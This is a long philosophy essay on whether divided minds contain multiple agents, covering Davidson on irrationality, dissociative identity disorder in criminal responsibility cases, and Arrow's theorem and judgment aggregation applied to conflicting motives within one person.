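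The revised account handles some of Hyman's examples of unintended action better than others. A boxer who ducks has been watching his opponent, ignoring the crowd and suppressing the urge to shut his eyes, so his executive system is clearly involved. Someone who ducks a cricket ball she notices half a second before it arrives has less time for any of that. The paper leaves open whether the executive system takes part in sleep-talking. The new criterion may therefore exclude some of the actions that made Hyman's approach attractive.

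### Is this a controlling component again?

Hyman wanted to do without any part that acts as the self, but the executive system seems like a candidate for that role. It sets goals and holds back impulses, so it strongly influences which impulses become action, as a controlling part would.

*On Action and Integration* grants that it gives one system a special role, but denies that this brings back the will. Many executive processes are unconscious, and together they are a set of functions, not an inner person. Psychologists long suspected that any central executive would have to be a homunculus, a little man in the head who does everything the theory was supposed to explain. Buehler answers that the system's abilities differ from the person's. No executive process can look for a robin the way a person can. One process keeps an image available, another damps down the noise of the lawnmower,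 and the looking is what they and the other systems achieve together.

The paper also argues that intentions wouldn't explain why actions are ours, even if every action came from an intention. Similarly, if everything people did were selfish, selfishness wouldn't be what made their movements actions.

These replies show that the executive system needn't be a self, but a part can be in control without being a self, as a thermostat controls the heating. Unlike Plato's reason, the executive system doesn't have to overcome a desire for the resulting action to be the person's own. When Leontius ran to the corpses, whatever had been holding him back had failed, but he still had to keep in mind where the bodies were, steer towards them and ignore distractions along the road. His executive system failed to stop the desire and then helped him to act on it, which is presumably why the running was his.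 If only the system's verdicts counted as his own, we would have to say that Leontius covered his head but that something else ran to the corpses.

The executive system therefore looks more like a coordinator than a ruler. The paper leaves open how hierarchical the coordination has to be, and it allows that other things may act without any such system. An anarchist commune with no leadership, if it can act as a group, would need a different account. The criterion also doesn't specify how much executive involvement is enough, which matters in cases like that of Leontius, where one executive function failed while the others worked.

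### One drinker

A woman has given up alcohol for a month. At a party, a friend offers her a glass of wine. She would love it, but she says, "No, thanks."

According to the combat model, her wish to keep her resolution was stronger than her wish for the wine. That may well be true, but the same description would fit if a fear of her father's disapproval, which she thinks is silly, had been the stronger force. Korsgaard would say that the wish for wine gave the woman an option, which she considered and rejected, and that the refusal is hers because this is how she decides things. If her fear had made her refuse before she could consider anything, the refusal would be attributable to the fear and not to her. But if she had made a habit of letting the fear determine her choices, the refusal would be hers in the way that Harriet's choices are Harriet's.

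Hyman would attribute the refusal to her whatever her motive, since she understood the offer and shook her head. But if the friend puts the glass on the table beside her and walks off, and she leaves it there, Hyman has no movement to attribute to her, as with the thirsty man's refusal. The executive account handles this case better.

An hour later she picks up the wine and drinks it, still thinking that she shouldn't. On Hyman's account and the executive one, she drank it, because her systems worked together well enough for her to reach past the candles without spilling any and go on talking to her neighbour. For Korsgaard, the drinking is clearly hers only if she let the craving move her to drink, not if it did so without her consent. Most people would say that she drank the wine in either case, and she probably would too. That favours the accounts based on cooperation between systems,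 at least for deciding who did what. But they don't explain why she will be annoyed with herself in the morning, whereas Korsgaard can say that the woman decided one thing and did another.

Korsgaard's explanation depends on a craving that makes proposals and a faculty that answers them. Taken literally, these are already two agents talking to each other.

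## Are the parts of a divided mind agents themselves?

If a conversation between a craving and reason is only a metaphor, as most people would assume, we need to know what the separate parts of a mind are and why anyone should believe in them. Donald Davidson gave the best-known modern argument for them in *Paradoxes of Irrationality*, a 1982 essay included in his *Problems of Rationality* (2004). He wanted to defend some of Sigmund Freud's most general ideas: that the mind contains semi-independent structures, that these are in some ways like people, and that they sometimes affect each other as physical forces do.

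### The man who went back to the park

Davidson takes his main example from one of Freud's case histories. A man walking in a park trips on a branch. He thinks it might hurt somebody, so he throws it into a hedge. On the tram home it occurs to him that the branch may be sticking out of the hedge and could hurt somebody else. He gets off, returns to the park, and puts the branch back where he found it.

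The man may be fussy, but so far he isn't irrational. Everything he does after tripping has an ordinary explanation, which is that he wants to protect other walkers and believes the branch is dangerous where it is. Davidson thinks that in such an explanation, the desire and belief must show what the man saw in the action and must also cause it.

Now suppose that, while still on the tram, he weighs the danger against the time and trouble of going back and concludes that it would be better to stay on. He gets off anyway. This is *akrasia*, and Bobonich reads the story of Leontius as a case of it too.

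Socrates thought that nobody knowingly acts against their better judgement. Davidson calls the general doctrine that no intentional action is irrational by the agent's own standards the "Plato Principle". He calls the opposite extreme the "Medea Principle", after the woman in Greek tragedy who begs her own hand not to kill her children. On this view, people act against their better judgement only when an alien force overwhelms their will. That would mean the man didn't leave the tram intentionally, and we could blame him only for not resisting harder. Davidson disagrees, because the man left the tram on purpose, to remove a danger.

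According to Davidson, the man is inconsistent only because he accepts the principle of continence, which tells him to act on whatever he judges best, everything considered, and then acts against it. Having reasons on both sides isn't irrational, since almost everyone does. The man's intention to go also doesn't strictly contradict his judgement about what is best. Davidson treats that judgement as conditional, meaning that staying on the tram is better in view of certain considerations, and a conditional judgement can't contradict an unconditional decision to go.

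When the man weighs his reasons, his desire to move the branch counts in favour of going back and is outweighed. The desire then makes him ignore the principle of continence, and gives him a reason to, since the principle stands in his way. But it is not a reason to think the principle is wrong, because wanting to move a branch doesn't show that acting on one's best judgement is a mistake. So Davidson thinks that in this second role the desire does nothing to justify going back.

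Davidson's simpler example is a young man who comes to believe he has shapely calves because he wishes he had them. The belief is pleasant, so he has a reason to want it, but his wish is not evidence that the belief is true.

### The flower in the garden

In both examples one mental state causes another without being a reason for it. Davidson argues that this is harder to understand than it sounds, and that we need to divide the mind to make sense of it:

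1. When we explain something in psychological terms, we normally cite a mental cause that is also a reason for it.
2. In a case of irrationality, the mental cause isn't a reason for its effect.
3. If we therefore describe the cause as a blind force, like a blow on the head, we lose the irrationality. What a blow on the head does to someone's thinking is merely non-rational.
4. If we describe the cause as a reason for its effect, we lose the irrationality again, because the effect turns out to be reasonable.
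5. But a mental state in one person can easily cause a mental state in another without being a reason for it.
6. So we can make sense of irrationality if parts of one mind are separate enough to affect each other in this way.

To illustrate step 5, Davidson imagines a gardener who grows a beautiful flower to lure a neighbour into the garden. The neighbour sees the flower, wants a closer look, and comes in. The gardener's wish for company caused the neighbour to want a closer look, but it wasn't the neighbour's reason for coming in, and the neighbour may know nothing about it.

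We are to imagine a boundary in the mind of the man on the tram. One side contains his sober judgement and the beliefs and desires that support it. The other contains his intention to go back and whatever supports that. Each side makes sense by itself. The boundary falls where something on one side affects something on the other without being a reason for it.

Davidson's parts of the mind overlap, unlike Plato's reason and appetite, so the same desire can belong to more than one part. The man weighed his desire to move the branch against his desire for an easy journey, so both desires must have been present in the part of his mind that did the weighing. In a later essay, Davidson calls the boundaries between parts "conceptual aids" to describing irrationality coherently. People don't discover these boundaries by looking inward.

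Davidson admits that this pattern isn't always irrational. Someone may hum a tune to help himself remember a name, though the tune is no reason to think of that name. A person may also disapprove of one of her own desires and set about changing it. Her reason for the change comes from her other values, not from the desire itself. So the kind of self-criticism that Frankfurt thought made us persons needs much the same structure as going back for the branch.

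### Little people

If parts of the mind have their own beliefs and aims, those parts can seem to be smaller people inside the head. Davidson mentions Jean-Paul Sartre's complaint that responsibility loses its point if we attribute intentions to parts of people rather than to the people themselves. And if we use a smaller person in the head to explain why the whole person acts irrationally, we still have to explain the smaller person.

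Davidson replies that the comparison with people needn't go that far. His account only requires that some of the man's thoughts combine, as beliefs and desires do in any action, and produce something that affects the man's other thoughts merely as a cause. No part has to be an agent, so the man in the park is the only agent on this account, and the intention to go back is his.

The British philosopher David Pears gave the parts a larger role. He asked why people don't stop themselves when they can see that they are being unreasonable, since that thought is normally enough to stop them. His answer, as Henden explains it in *Weakness of Will and Divisions of the Mind*, is that another part of the mind has its own goal and keeps the thought from having its usual effect. On this view, such a part is a centre of agency that can plan and manipulate. When the woman at the party picked up the wine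 after all, the part of her that wanted it might have suggested to the rest that a month was an arbitrary length of time.

The complaint about little people is much stronger against Pears. If the woman's sensible part is really sensible, it should notice the excuse is feeble. If it accepts the excuse anyway, it is irrational too, and we seem to need an irrational part within it to explain why. Gardner, another critic of Pears, thinks the regress runs the other way and puts rational parts inside irrational ones. Henden says the original difficulty comes back at a deeper level in either case.

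Explaining a mind by a series of little people inside it can be harmless if each is much simpler than the one it helps to explain. The executive processes in Buehler's robin example are simple enough, since none of them can look for a bird. Pears's parts can't be that simple, because they have to outwit a person.

Henden also finds Pears's account circular. The boundary forms when the warning thought fails to have its normal effect. But the irrational part is supposed to have caused that failure, so it would have had to act before it existed. Pears could reply that the part already existed and the failure only revealed it. He would then need another explanation of what makes it a separate part.

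### Can we explain irrationality without parts?

The philosopher John Heil thinks we can explain irrationality without dividing the mind. In *Davidson on Irrationality and Division*, Amen discusses Heil's example of someone who insults a man called Wayne despite judging it better not to. Heil's explanation is that the speaker's desire to insult Wayne was stronger than the importance he gave it would suggest. The man on the tram may likewise have thought it fairly unimportant to move the branch and still have wanted very badly to do it.

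Amen defends Davidson by arguing that Heil has explained how someone comes to act against his judgement, but not how we can describe him without contradiction. Davidson regards an intention as a kind of unconditional judgement in favour of acting. The man's best judgement and the principle of continence together support staying on the tram, while his intention supports leaving it. If both were in plain view in one undivided mind, we would have to attribute something like "p and not-p" to him. Davidson thinks that an interpreter who attributes such an obvious contradiction to someone has probably misinterpreted him. If the mind has parts, we can say that the man accepts p and accepts not-p but never puts the two together.

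This defence depends heavily on treating intentions as judgements. If an intention is a commitment to do something rather than an opinion about what is best, a man can intend to go back while believing that he shouldn't. He is at odds with himself, but he doesn't hold contradictory beliefs. Heil's explanation then seems to be enough.

Henden agrees with Heil that the parts are unnecessary, and he objects to the comparison with the flower. The gardener's wish affects the neighbour only indirectly, through the flower, but Henden thinks a desire can also work indirectly within one undivided mind, by making someone overlook her own principles. He also thinks that Davidson's dilemma conflates two senses of "reason", a reason that justifies an action in the agent's own eyes and a reason that motivates her. The man's desire to move the branch motivated him and had some weight, though other considerations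 outweighed it.

We still have to explain why a desire is sometimes stronger than the agent thinks is warranted. Henden describes several familiar ways this happens, none of which requires a boundary in the mind. Someone who has decided not to drink notices how calming a glass of wine would be, and the thought strengthens her desire without changing her judgement. Someone who planned an early night finds staying up more attractive at bedtime because it is now so close. A smoker who is trying to quit accepts a cigarette to end the unpleasant tension of wanting it.

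Henden seems right about *akrasia*, but Davidson has a better case on self-deception. In *Deception and Division*, he describes Carlos, who has failed his driving test twice and whose instructor has been discouraging. Carlos knows the evidence points to another failure. The thought is painful, so he dwells on the hopeful signs, such as his charm and knowing the examiner, until he believes he will pass. Davidson insists that Carlos must still be aware of the evidence against him, because this awareness keeps him working on the happier belief.

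It isn't enough to say that one of Carlos's beliefs is stronger than the other. A strong desire can coexist with a weaker opposite one, but we expect someone who compares two contradictory beliefs to give one of them up. Carlos doesn't, so something must be keeping him from comparing them. Calling it a boundary doesn't explain how it works, but it is a fair description of what needs explaining. (Pears thinks that a successful self-deceiver forgets how he came by his belief. If so, he ends up consistent, and needs no boundary.)

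### Divided minds and the holism of attitudes

Davidson raises what may be the most serious objection to his own view. As a holist about attitudes, he thinks each belief or desire has its content only because of its connections with many others. We can't say that someone believes a piece of ice is melting unless he also has many true beliefs about ice, water and cold. This is why Davidson's interpreter has to assume that people are mostly consistent. But Davidson divided the mind to allow inconsistent attitudes in the same person.

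He answers that it is a matter of degree. We can easily understand a lapse when everything around it makes sense. As the inconsistencies multiply, it becomes less clear what the person thinks at all, and eventually there are no thoughts left that we could call irrational.

This seems a good answer, but it limits how separate the parts can be. Carlos's belief that he will pass and his belief that he will fail contradict each other only if they are about the same test. For that, both must be connected to the same large body of beliefs about cars, examiners and licences. Davidson accepts this, and says that the two parts of Carlos's mind overlap almost completely. It would be odd to call either part an agent, since each consists of nearly everything Carlos thinks plus one of these two beliefs.

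On Henden's reading, Davidson's parts may also last no longer than the irrational act, so the mind of the man on the tram might no longer be divided by the time he reaches the hedge. Critics object that these parts can't explain the man's irrationality, because Davidson uses that irrationality to define them. Henden thinks this objection misunderstands Davidson, who meant only that part of the man's mind is controlling him. But Henden doubts that this adds anything to saying that the man's strongest motive prevailed over his judgement.

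Sebastian Gardner proposes that a part of the mind is a lasting cluster of attitudes around one of the person's long-standing goals. Attitudes in a cluster support one another, and the better they fit together, the harder it is for the rest of the mind to absorb them. In Henden's illustration, a man at a party has one cluster built around pleasure and another around achievement. His desire for another drink joins the pleasure cluster, which strengthens the desire.

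Henden grants that minds probably contain such clusters. But if all our attitudes belong to some cluster, sensible behaviour comes from clusters too, and we still don't know why the man acts on his love of pleasure rather than his ambition tonight.

Pears defines the parts of a divided mind as agents, and they run into the regress. Gardner doesn't define parts as agents, but the ones he describes seem to be good candidates because they have goals and beliefs and last for years. Such a cluster would be a much stronger candidate if it also had its own memories and took turns controlling the body.

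### Alters

People with dissociative identity disorder, formerly called multiple personality disorder, seem to have parts of this kind. For a diagnosis, the American Psychiatric Association's 1994 manual, quoted in *Social, Cognitive, and Neural Constraints on Subjectivity and Agency*, requires at least two "distinct identities or personality states" that repeatedly take control. These are called alters, and the one usually in charge is the host. Patients also have memory gaps too large for ordinary forgetfulness to explain.

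The American philosopher Stephen Braude warns that it is hard to generalise about how alters are related. How much one alter seems to know of another's thoughts and feelings ranges from nothing to a good deal. Occasionally two alters seem to be in control together, as when one patient told Braude, "I'm mostly Jane right now." In such cases the patient may appear to be fighting with herself.

People have long disputed where the condition comes from and whether it is a genuine disorder. In an interview with Antrobus (2016), *On Dissociative Identity Disorder*, the philosopher Michelle Maiese traced it to extreme, seemingly unsolvable conflict in early childhood. Sceptics suspect that treatment produces it. Thomasma, in *Moral and metaphysical reflections on multiple personality disorder*, cites Frederick Crews, who dismisses psychoanalysis as a pseudo-science and blames the methods therapists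 used to recover lost memories.

The dispute doesn't settle whether alters are agents. A therapist's suggestions might have helped produce an alter that now has its own aims and can control the body, just as parents help produce a child who is an agent. But if the patient is only playing a role, however sincerely, the alter's apparent intentions are the patient's.

### One person or several?

The *multiple persons thesis* is that the body of a patient with DID literally contains more than one person. Matthews (2003), in *Establishing Personal Identity in Cases of DID*, names Elyn Saks and Jennifer Radden among its supporters. They can point out that the alters seem independent. Each seems to have its own character and way of taking control, and often to have no memory of what the others have done. Matthews thinks that anyone who shares Parfit's view of personal identity is implicitly committed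 to the thesis, at least when the alters are complex enough to count as persons.

Matthews prefers the *single person thesis*. On his version, the disorder breaks up one personality, and alters are states in which the patient loses control of her actions and is badly mistaken about who she is. He counts Braude among the thesis's supporters. So one can believe that two alters sometimes share control of a body without believing they are two people.

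It is difficult to prove that the alters in multiple personality disorder are all one person. The philosopher Walter Sinnott-Armstrong and the psychologist Stephen Behnke proposed a test in *Responsibility in Cases of Multiple Personality Disorder* (2000). Matthews explains it using their example of Mel, who starts school a year before he develops the disorder. Suppose each of his alters remembers his first day at school. Only one boy had that day, so Sinnott-Armstrong and Behnke conclude that the alters who remember it are the same person. Alters who have no memory in common can still pass the test if therapy could have given them one. The alters also share a working brain, which is part of the test.

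Matthews replies with the case of Gaz, whose life is just like Mel's until 1996, when surgeons separate the halves of his brain and put each half into a new body. Both resulting people remember Gaz's first day at school, but they are obviously two people, so the shared memory can't be enough to make them one person.

Sinnott-Armstrong and Behnke could fairly point out that, unlike Mel's alters, Gaz's successors no longer share a brain. But Matthews thinks the shared brain isn't enough to support the argument, because everyone agrees that each patient has only one brain, and that is why the cases are puzzling.

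They also suggest that a shared memory is at least *evidence* of a single person. Normally it is, because if a suspect remembers something that only the culprit experienced, we can assume that thousands of other memories, habits and plans connect them too. Matthews seems right that we can't assume this in a disorder whose symptoms include missing connections. But his argument shows only that the memory test fails, not that the patient is more than one person.

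A better test would not settle how many agents there are either. Alters might be separate agents within one person, as Schechter thinks a split-brain patient's hemispheres are. If an alter gets drunk and the host finds out from a hangover and a letter from the police, the host has learnt about the evening indirectly, much as another person might. By Schechter's test of direct and indirect interaction, these two look like separate agents. But alters who know each other's thoughts without such clues look much less separate, so the answer may differ between pairs of alters, even within the same patient.

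### Two women in court

Courts have to answer this question. Behnke's *Assessing the Criminal Responsibility of Individuals with Multiple Personality Disorder* describes how they have struggled with it, and two American cases have become standard examples.

Robin Grimsley received her diagnosis in 1977 and spent five years in psychotherapy. According to her, news of a lump in her breast made her dissociate into Jennifer, who was impulsive, angry and fearful, and had a drinking problem. When Grimsley was charged with drunk driving, she argued that she had no control over Jennifer, was unaware of what Jennifer was doing, and remembered none of it. Matthews reports that an Ohio court rejected this defence in 1982 because only one person had driven the car, and that same person was now accused. For the court, it didn't matter which state of consciousness she was in, as long as she was conscious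 and acting of her own volition.

In the other case, a woman named Denny-Shaffer carried out a fairly elaborate plan. She took a baby from a hospital, along with some blood and a placenta, which she used to persuade her boyfriend and family that she had given birth. She looked after the baby until the authorities caught her a few weeks later. At her trial for kidnapping, she argued that she had been neither aware of nor in control of the alter who did it. A federal appeals court found in her favour in 1993, reasoning that her host personality wasn't in control at the time and couldn't appreciate that what the alter was doing was wrong.

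Both courts in effect judged the whole defendant by the sanity of one part, but they chose different parts. Sinnott-Armstrong and Behnke (2001) explain in *Criminal Law and Multiple Personality Disorder* that the test in Grimsley's case applies to whichever alter is in control. Jennifer, the alter in control, wasn't insane, so Grimsley as a whole was accountable. The court in Denny-Shaffer's case applied its test to the host.

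If each court had used the other's test, it might have reached the opposite verdict. Robin Grimsley would have had a good defence, assuming she told the truth, and the case against Denny-Shaffer would have depended on whether the alter who took the baby was sane.

Other courts have been less receptive. *Dissociative identity disorder*, a review for clinicians, lists a 1988 murder case in which the court refused to treat alters as an excuse. In a 1998 murder case and a 2000 sexual assault case, the courts wouldn't admit evidence of the disorder because they didn't think it was scientifically reliable. Shuman (1996) similarly argues in *Commentary on "Multiple Personality and Moral Responsibility"* that we need to know whether the condition exists before debating its legal consequences.

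### Whose intention was it?

Sinnott-Armstrong and Behnke think people with the disorder are normally responsible for what they do. They think a defendant should escape responsibility only if she was insane at the time of the act, which typically means she was delusional. If Grimsley and Jennifer are the same person and Jennifer was sane, Grimsley is responsible. According to Matthews, they defend the judgment against her but disagree with the test the court applied, and they hedge about the actual outcome because some important facts aren't clear.

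One problem with this proposal is that it ignores what the alter may be missing. Jennifer may have known that driving drunk is wrong, but the things that would normally stop someone, such as a promise to her family or the memory of a previous accident, may be available only to Robin. Kennett and Matthews, in *Identity, control and responsibility*, find the proposal worrying. They believe that there is one person, but that the disorder severely undermines her self-control, so there is good reason to think she is neither sane nor responsible for the crime. She does have a responsibility to deal with her condition once she knows it could be harmful. Grimsley had known about hers for years, so on this view it would matter whether she had taken any precautions.

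According to Matthews, Braude thinks that counting persons is irrelevant and that what matters is whether the agent controlled the action and could judge it morally. Matthews replies that counting persons can't be entirely irrelevant, because the defendant didn't commit the act if somebody else did.

Maiese (2017), in *Dissociative Identity Disorder, Ambivalence, and Responsibility*, also believes that there is only one person. Maiese thinks the patient has delusions of disownership, which means that she takes parts of her own mental life to be somebody else's. The patient is also extremely ambivalent. Her deepest needs conflict, and she forms alters so that she doesn't have to give up any of them. Maiese thinks this damages the patient's ability to *exercise* autonomous agency but leaves the capacity itself intact, much as a pianist with a broken wrist hasn't forgotten how to play. Maiese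 concludes that the patient is "weakly responsible" for the wrong she does.

The table below applies these views to Grimsley. The middle column contains what they seem to imply about her intention to drive.

| View | Whose intention was it? | Is Grimsley responsible? |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Multiple persons thesis | Jennifer's alone | No, because somebody else drove |
| Sinnott-Armstrong and Behnke | Grimsley's, while Jennifer was in control | Yes, unless she was insane at the time |
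| Kennett and Matthews | Grimsley's, but she had too little control over it | Not for driving, but perhaps for not managing her condition |
| Maiese | Grimsley's, though she disowns it | Weakly |

The multiple persons thesis explains the intention most simply, but it gives the worst guidance on how to respond to it. If Jennifer is guilty and Robin is innocent, no court can punish Jennifer without also locking up Robin.

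The single-person views avoid this, but they attribute to Grimsley an intention that she can't recall, reconsider or give up for most of the week. Maiese at least offers some explanation of why the intention is hers: the needs Jennifer expresses were Grimsley's from the start, and Grimsley formed Jennifer to cope with them. This is a good reason to attribute the needs to Grimsley, but less clearly a reason to attribute to her everything Jennifer later decides to do about them, since parts that begin as one person's way of coping may go on to make their own plans.

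### Agents inside agents

Roelofs argues in *Rational Agency without Self-Knowledge* that parts and wholes can be agents at the same time. The discussion so far has treated the intention to drive as belonging to either Jennifer or Grimsley, as if only one of them could be an agent.

Roelofs's example is a couple about a hundred years from now, Alfie and Bettie, who have implants that connect their brains. Each can move the other's body and correct the other's thoughts. They have the same evidence and the same reasons for acting, and they no longer think "I", only "we". One day Bettie concludes that they don't need any bread. Alfie's thinking corrects her, and because he is near the shop, her new conclusion sets his legs moving. We can describe this as two people helping each other, or as one couple changing its mind and sending its nearer body to the shop. Roelofs thinks both are true descriptions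 of the same events.

The philosopher Carol Rovane would say that only one agent is left. She counts agents by their *rational points of view*, which are, roughly, sets of thoughts and plans that come with a commitment to making them all fit together. Alfie and Bettie seem to share one, so on her view they have become a single agent with two bodies.

Roelofs replies that a point of view can contain smaller points of view, because thoughts can be more or less tightly connected. Signals may travel more slowly between the two brains than within each, so that Alfie's thoughts affect one another more readily than they affect Bettie's. If Alfie also tends to jump to conclusions and Bettie likes to be certain, they will sometimes disagree, and one may briefly try to move a body that the other is holding still. This is much easier to explain if Alfie, Bettie and the couple are all agents.

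We tend to stop calling something an agent once it is part of a larger one, just as we don't call the left half of a boulder a rock until somebody breaks it off. Roelofs thinks this is a fact about our words, not about minds. Rovane could answer that we use the word "agent" to pick out those we can talk to and reason with, and nobody can say anything to Alfie without Bettie hearing it. Roelofs accepts this but points out that we also use the word to explain behaviour, and for that purpose it can help to count the parts as agents. Both seem right, which may be why a judge and a psychologist could count agents differently without either making a mistake.

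According to Roelofs, a mind contains smaller agents only if its thoughts really form clusters of this kind, which we have to find out case by case. The man on the tram is plainly an agent, but his mind probably doesn't contain smaller ones. We can explain his trip back to the park by the strength of one desire, and adding a second agent who cares about branches would explain nothing more.

In Grimsley's case, by contrast, if her account is accurate, it is hard to explain her behaviour that evening without treating Jennifer as an agent, but it seems doubtful that Grimsley as a whole is one. Alfie and Bettie make up one agent because each can use what the other knows and correct the other's mistakes, and Robin could do neither with Jennifer. Still, somebody kept up the psychotherapy for five years, presumably for the sake of the whole woman. If Grimsley and Jennifer are both agents, it may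 be true that Jennifer intended to drive and that Grimsley drove, but it doesn't follow that Grimsley intended to drive.

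## Can one set of preferences be put together from conflicting motives?

Jennifer's intention to drive came from only one part of Grimsley, so it may not have been Grimsley's own. Perhaps a whole person's attitudes come from all her parts together, as a committee's decision comes from its members' votes. If there is a rule for combining the parts' preferences, a divided mind could have one set of preferences even if no part is in control.

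### Three motives and three jobs

Suppose a woman has three job offers. Job A pays best, job B is nearest to her family, and job C is the most interesting. Three motives bear on her choice, and they rank the jobs differently. (A motive "ranks" the jobs only in the sense that she would rank them that way if she cared about nothing else.)

| Motive | Best | Middle | Worst |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
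| Money | A | B | C |
| Family | B | C | A |
| Interest | C | A | B |

She could rank the offers by what most of her motives favour. Money and interest favour A over B, money and family favour B over C, and family and interest favour C over A. Majority rule therefore puts A above B, B above C, and C above A, which is a cycle, so it gives her no ranking. If she held offer A, she would pay a little to swap it for C, a little more to swap C for B, and a little more to swap B for A, ending up with the offer she started with and less money.

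She could avoid an endless cycle of comparisons by comparing two jobs and then comparing the winner with the third. But then the job she leaves until last always wins. Vienneau (2010), in *Faustian Agents*, rejects pairwise voting within a person because the result depends on the order of the votes.

A more cautious rule ranks one job above another only if the first satisfies every motive better. This ranking is never circular, but none of these jobs satisfies every motive better than another does, so the rule leaves them all unranked. It would help her only to reject a fourth job that was worse than C in every respect.

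She could also score the jobs, giving each job two points for every motive that ranks it first, one for every motive that ranks it second and none for last place. If the motives count equally, every job scores three, so she has to weight them differently to break the tie. With money at 3 and the others at 2, A scores 8, B scores 7 and C scores 6. This is a proper ranking, but it is the same as the ranking by money alone. Giving the extra weight to family instead produces the order B, C, A, and giving it to interest produces C, A, B, so whatever sets the weights determines which job she takes.

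If a controlling part sets the weights, its judgement determines the result and the rule only calculates it. *Subagents, akrasia, and coherence in humans*, a forum post, describes how weights might arise without a controlling part. On one model of the basal ganglia, a group of structures deep in the brain, different brain systems send in bids for or against an action, and the bids suppress one another until one action dominates. The post gives the example of a diner whose hunger keeps him at the table until two velociraptors come in through the window. His threat system then sends a much stronger bid, and he runs. A system's bids also carry more weight when its concerns are more important, and evolution and culture have shaped the mechanisms that assign this weight.

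Weights could exist without a ruler in this way, but they might not be the woman's own. If natural selection has made her anxious about money because anxious people left more descendants, she may reasonably think that money has too much weight in her decisions.

### Arrow's theorem

In 1951 the American economist Kenneth Arrow proved that a cleverer rule wouldn't solve the problem. He was thinking of voters, but his conditions apply to motives as well:

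1. The rule works for every combination of consistent rankings that the motives might have.
2. If every motive ranks one option above another, so does the whole.
3. The whole's ranking of two options depends only on how the motives rank those two.
4. No single motive determines the whole's ranking regardless of the others.
5. The result is always a complete ranking without circles.

Arrow showed that when there are at least three options, no rule for combining the rankings of two or more motives can meet all of these conditions. Majority rule and unanimity both fail the last condition, because majority rule can rank options in a circle and unanimity can leave some pairs of options unranked.

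Adding up points fails condition 3. Suppose the woman gives family the extra weight, so that B beats A by 8 points to 6. Then the company offering job C moves its office further from her family than job A is. Family now ranks the jobs B, A, C, so A gains one point from family, which has a weight of 3 and raises A's total to 9. Job A now beats job B, although none of her motives has changed its ranking of A against B.

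The theorem implies that no rule of this kind can produce a single ranking from every set of conflicting motives, though majority rule does so for many sets. So if a person's motives do produce a single ranking, that is partly because of the particular motives she happens to have.

### Arrow inside one person

Arrow's theorem is a problem for individuals as well as groups if a person's preferences have to come from several motives that rank the options differently. It then threatens the common view, which Kavka (1991) describes in *Is Individual Choice Less Problematic than Collective Choice?*, that a person's choices accurately reflect her underlying preferences or values, so that we can explain a rational person's actions as maximising value.

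Ian Steedman and Ulrich Krause had already applied the theorem to a single decision-maker in 1986, in a chapter named after Goethe's Faust, who complains that two souls live in his breast. Vienneau describes such agents as ranking outcomes on several scales that have no common measure. In general, they can't have one overall ranking, but they can still have a method of picking the best options from any menu, with ties allowed. Krause calls this method the agent's "character". He also lets the separate rankings change with experience.

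This seems a fair description of how people differ. Two women with the same three motives and the same three offers might take different jobs because one nearly always puts her family first. But a character has to come from somewhere, just as weights do. Choosing from menus also doesn't escape the theorem entirely. According to *Democracy and Interdependent Preferences*, Hansson showed that no method of choosing that meets conditions like Arrow's produces a choice in every case.

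A better way out is to let the rule use more than rankings. Arrow's rules use only rankings, so they leave out how strongly a motive favours one option over another and how the strengths of different motives compare. The familiar defence of this for societies is that nobody knows how to measure whether one voter's disappointment is greater than another's. But the woman may have been short of money and also have lived far from her family, and remember very well which was worse. If so, she can add up the strengths of her motives instead of their ranks and get an ordering.

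However, the strength of a motive can mean how hard it pulls or how much it matters. Frankfurt's unwilling addict has a craving that pulls harder than any of his other motives, but he thinks it should count for nothing. If we add up the pulls, we return to the combat model, in which the stronger side wins. If we add up importance, something has to judge how important each motive is. The agent might reach that judgement by consulting all her motives, but then she needs a rule for combining what they contribute.

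The ban on a dictator also matters less inside a person, because ignoring a motive, such as a taste for interesting work, isn't unfair to it in the way that ignoring a voter is unfair to the voter. Letting one motive decide everything would be consistent, as it was for the collector who arranged his whole life around a painting. But it would make that motive the controlling component, which a rule for combining motives was supposed to avoid.

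A person's motives also need not be able to conflict in every possible way. They develop together and affect one another, whereas voters can form their opinions separately. Someone who has lived abroad for years may come to care less about being near her family. If her motives never produce a circular ranking, majority rule is enough to combine them into one set of preferences, but her history, rather than the rule, then explains her unity.

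One could also give up the demand for a single ranking. Levi (1982) mentions the economist James Buchanan's complaint about Arrow's treatment of voting and markets. Buchanan thought that voting and markets are ways for individuals to reach decisions, and that nobody should expect a society to have its own ranking. The complaint is harder to make about a person, because we normally suppose there is something she prefers.

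### When the majority contradicts itself

Beliefs raise a similar problem. Suppose the woman will accept job A only if the company is financially sound (p) and the manager is honest (q), and that three parts of her mind have formed separate opinions.

| | p | q | p and q |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Part 1 | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Part 2 | Yes | No | No |
| Part 3 | No | Yes | No |
| Majority | Yes | Yes | No |

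Each part is consistent, but the majority view is that the company is sound, that the manager is honest, and that these claims are not both true.

The philosophers Christian List and Philip Pettit use a table like this for groups of people. Legal scholars had noticed the problem in courts, where two of three judges may find that there was a valid contract, and a different two that the defendant's conduct would breach it, though only one judge thinks both and so finds him liable. List and Pettit (2002), in *Aggregating Sets of Judgments*, proved that the trouble isn't peculiar to majority voting. They set three conditions on a rule for combining judgements:

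- *Universal domain.* The rule accepts any combination of individually rational opinions.
- *Anonymity.* It gives no member's opinions special weight.
- *Systematicity.* It treats all propositions alike, so that two propositions with the same supporters get the same verdict.

No rule that meets these conditions can always produce a set of judgements that is complete, is consistent, and includes whatever follows from it. In a sequel, List and Pettit (2004) compare this result with Arrow's. The two are related, but they argue that neither is a trivial consequence of the other.

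Groups can avoid this result in several ways, each with a drawback. They can appoint an authority whose judgements count as everyone's. They can also require more than a bare majority. With three propositions, requiring more than two thirds rules out contradictions, but the woman's three parts would then have to be unanimous, and they don't all agree about anything. Majority voting can also give consistent results if the members' opinions happen to follow a certain pattern. If an odd number of people can be arranged from left to right so that, on every question, those who say yes are all on one side of those who say no, the majority always agrees with the person in the middle, who is consistent.

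A mind can give up anonymity and systematicity more easily than a committee can. If the question is whether it's raining, a belief based on looking out of the window should count for more than a hunch or a belief based on last week's forecast. But if some beliefs count for more than others, the mind's view on a question is no longer simply what most of its parts hold.

### Overruling the parts

*Groups with Minds of Their Own* (Pettit 2003) describes three workers who own a company and are considering whether to give up a pay rise to buy protection against electric shocks. They agree that they should do this only if the danger is serious, the protection would work, and they can bear the loss of pay. One worker doubts that the protection would work, another doubts that the danger is serious, and the third doubts that they can bear the loss. All three therefore oppose the sacrifice, even though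 each reason for it has the support of two of them. If the group follows the majority view on each reason, it will make a sacrifice that every member thinks is a mistake.

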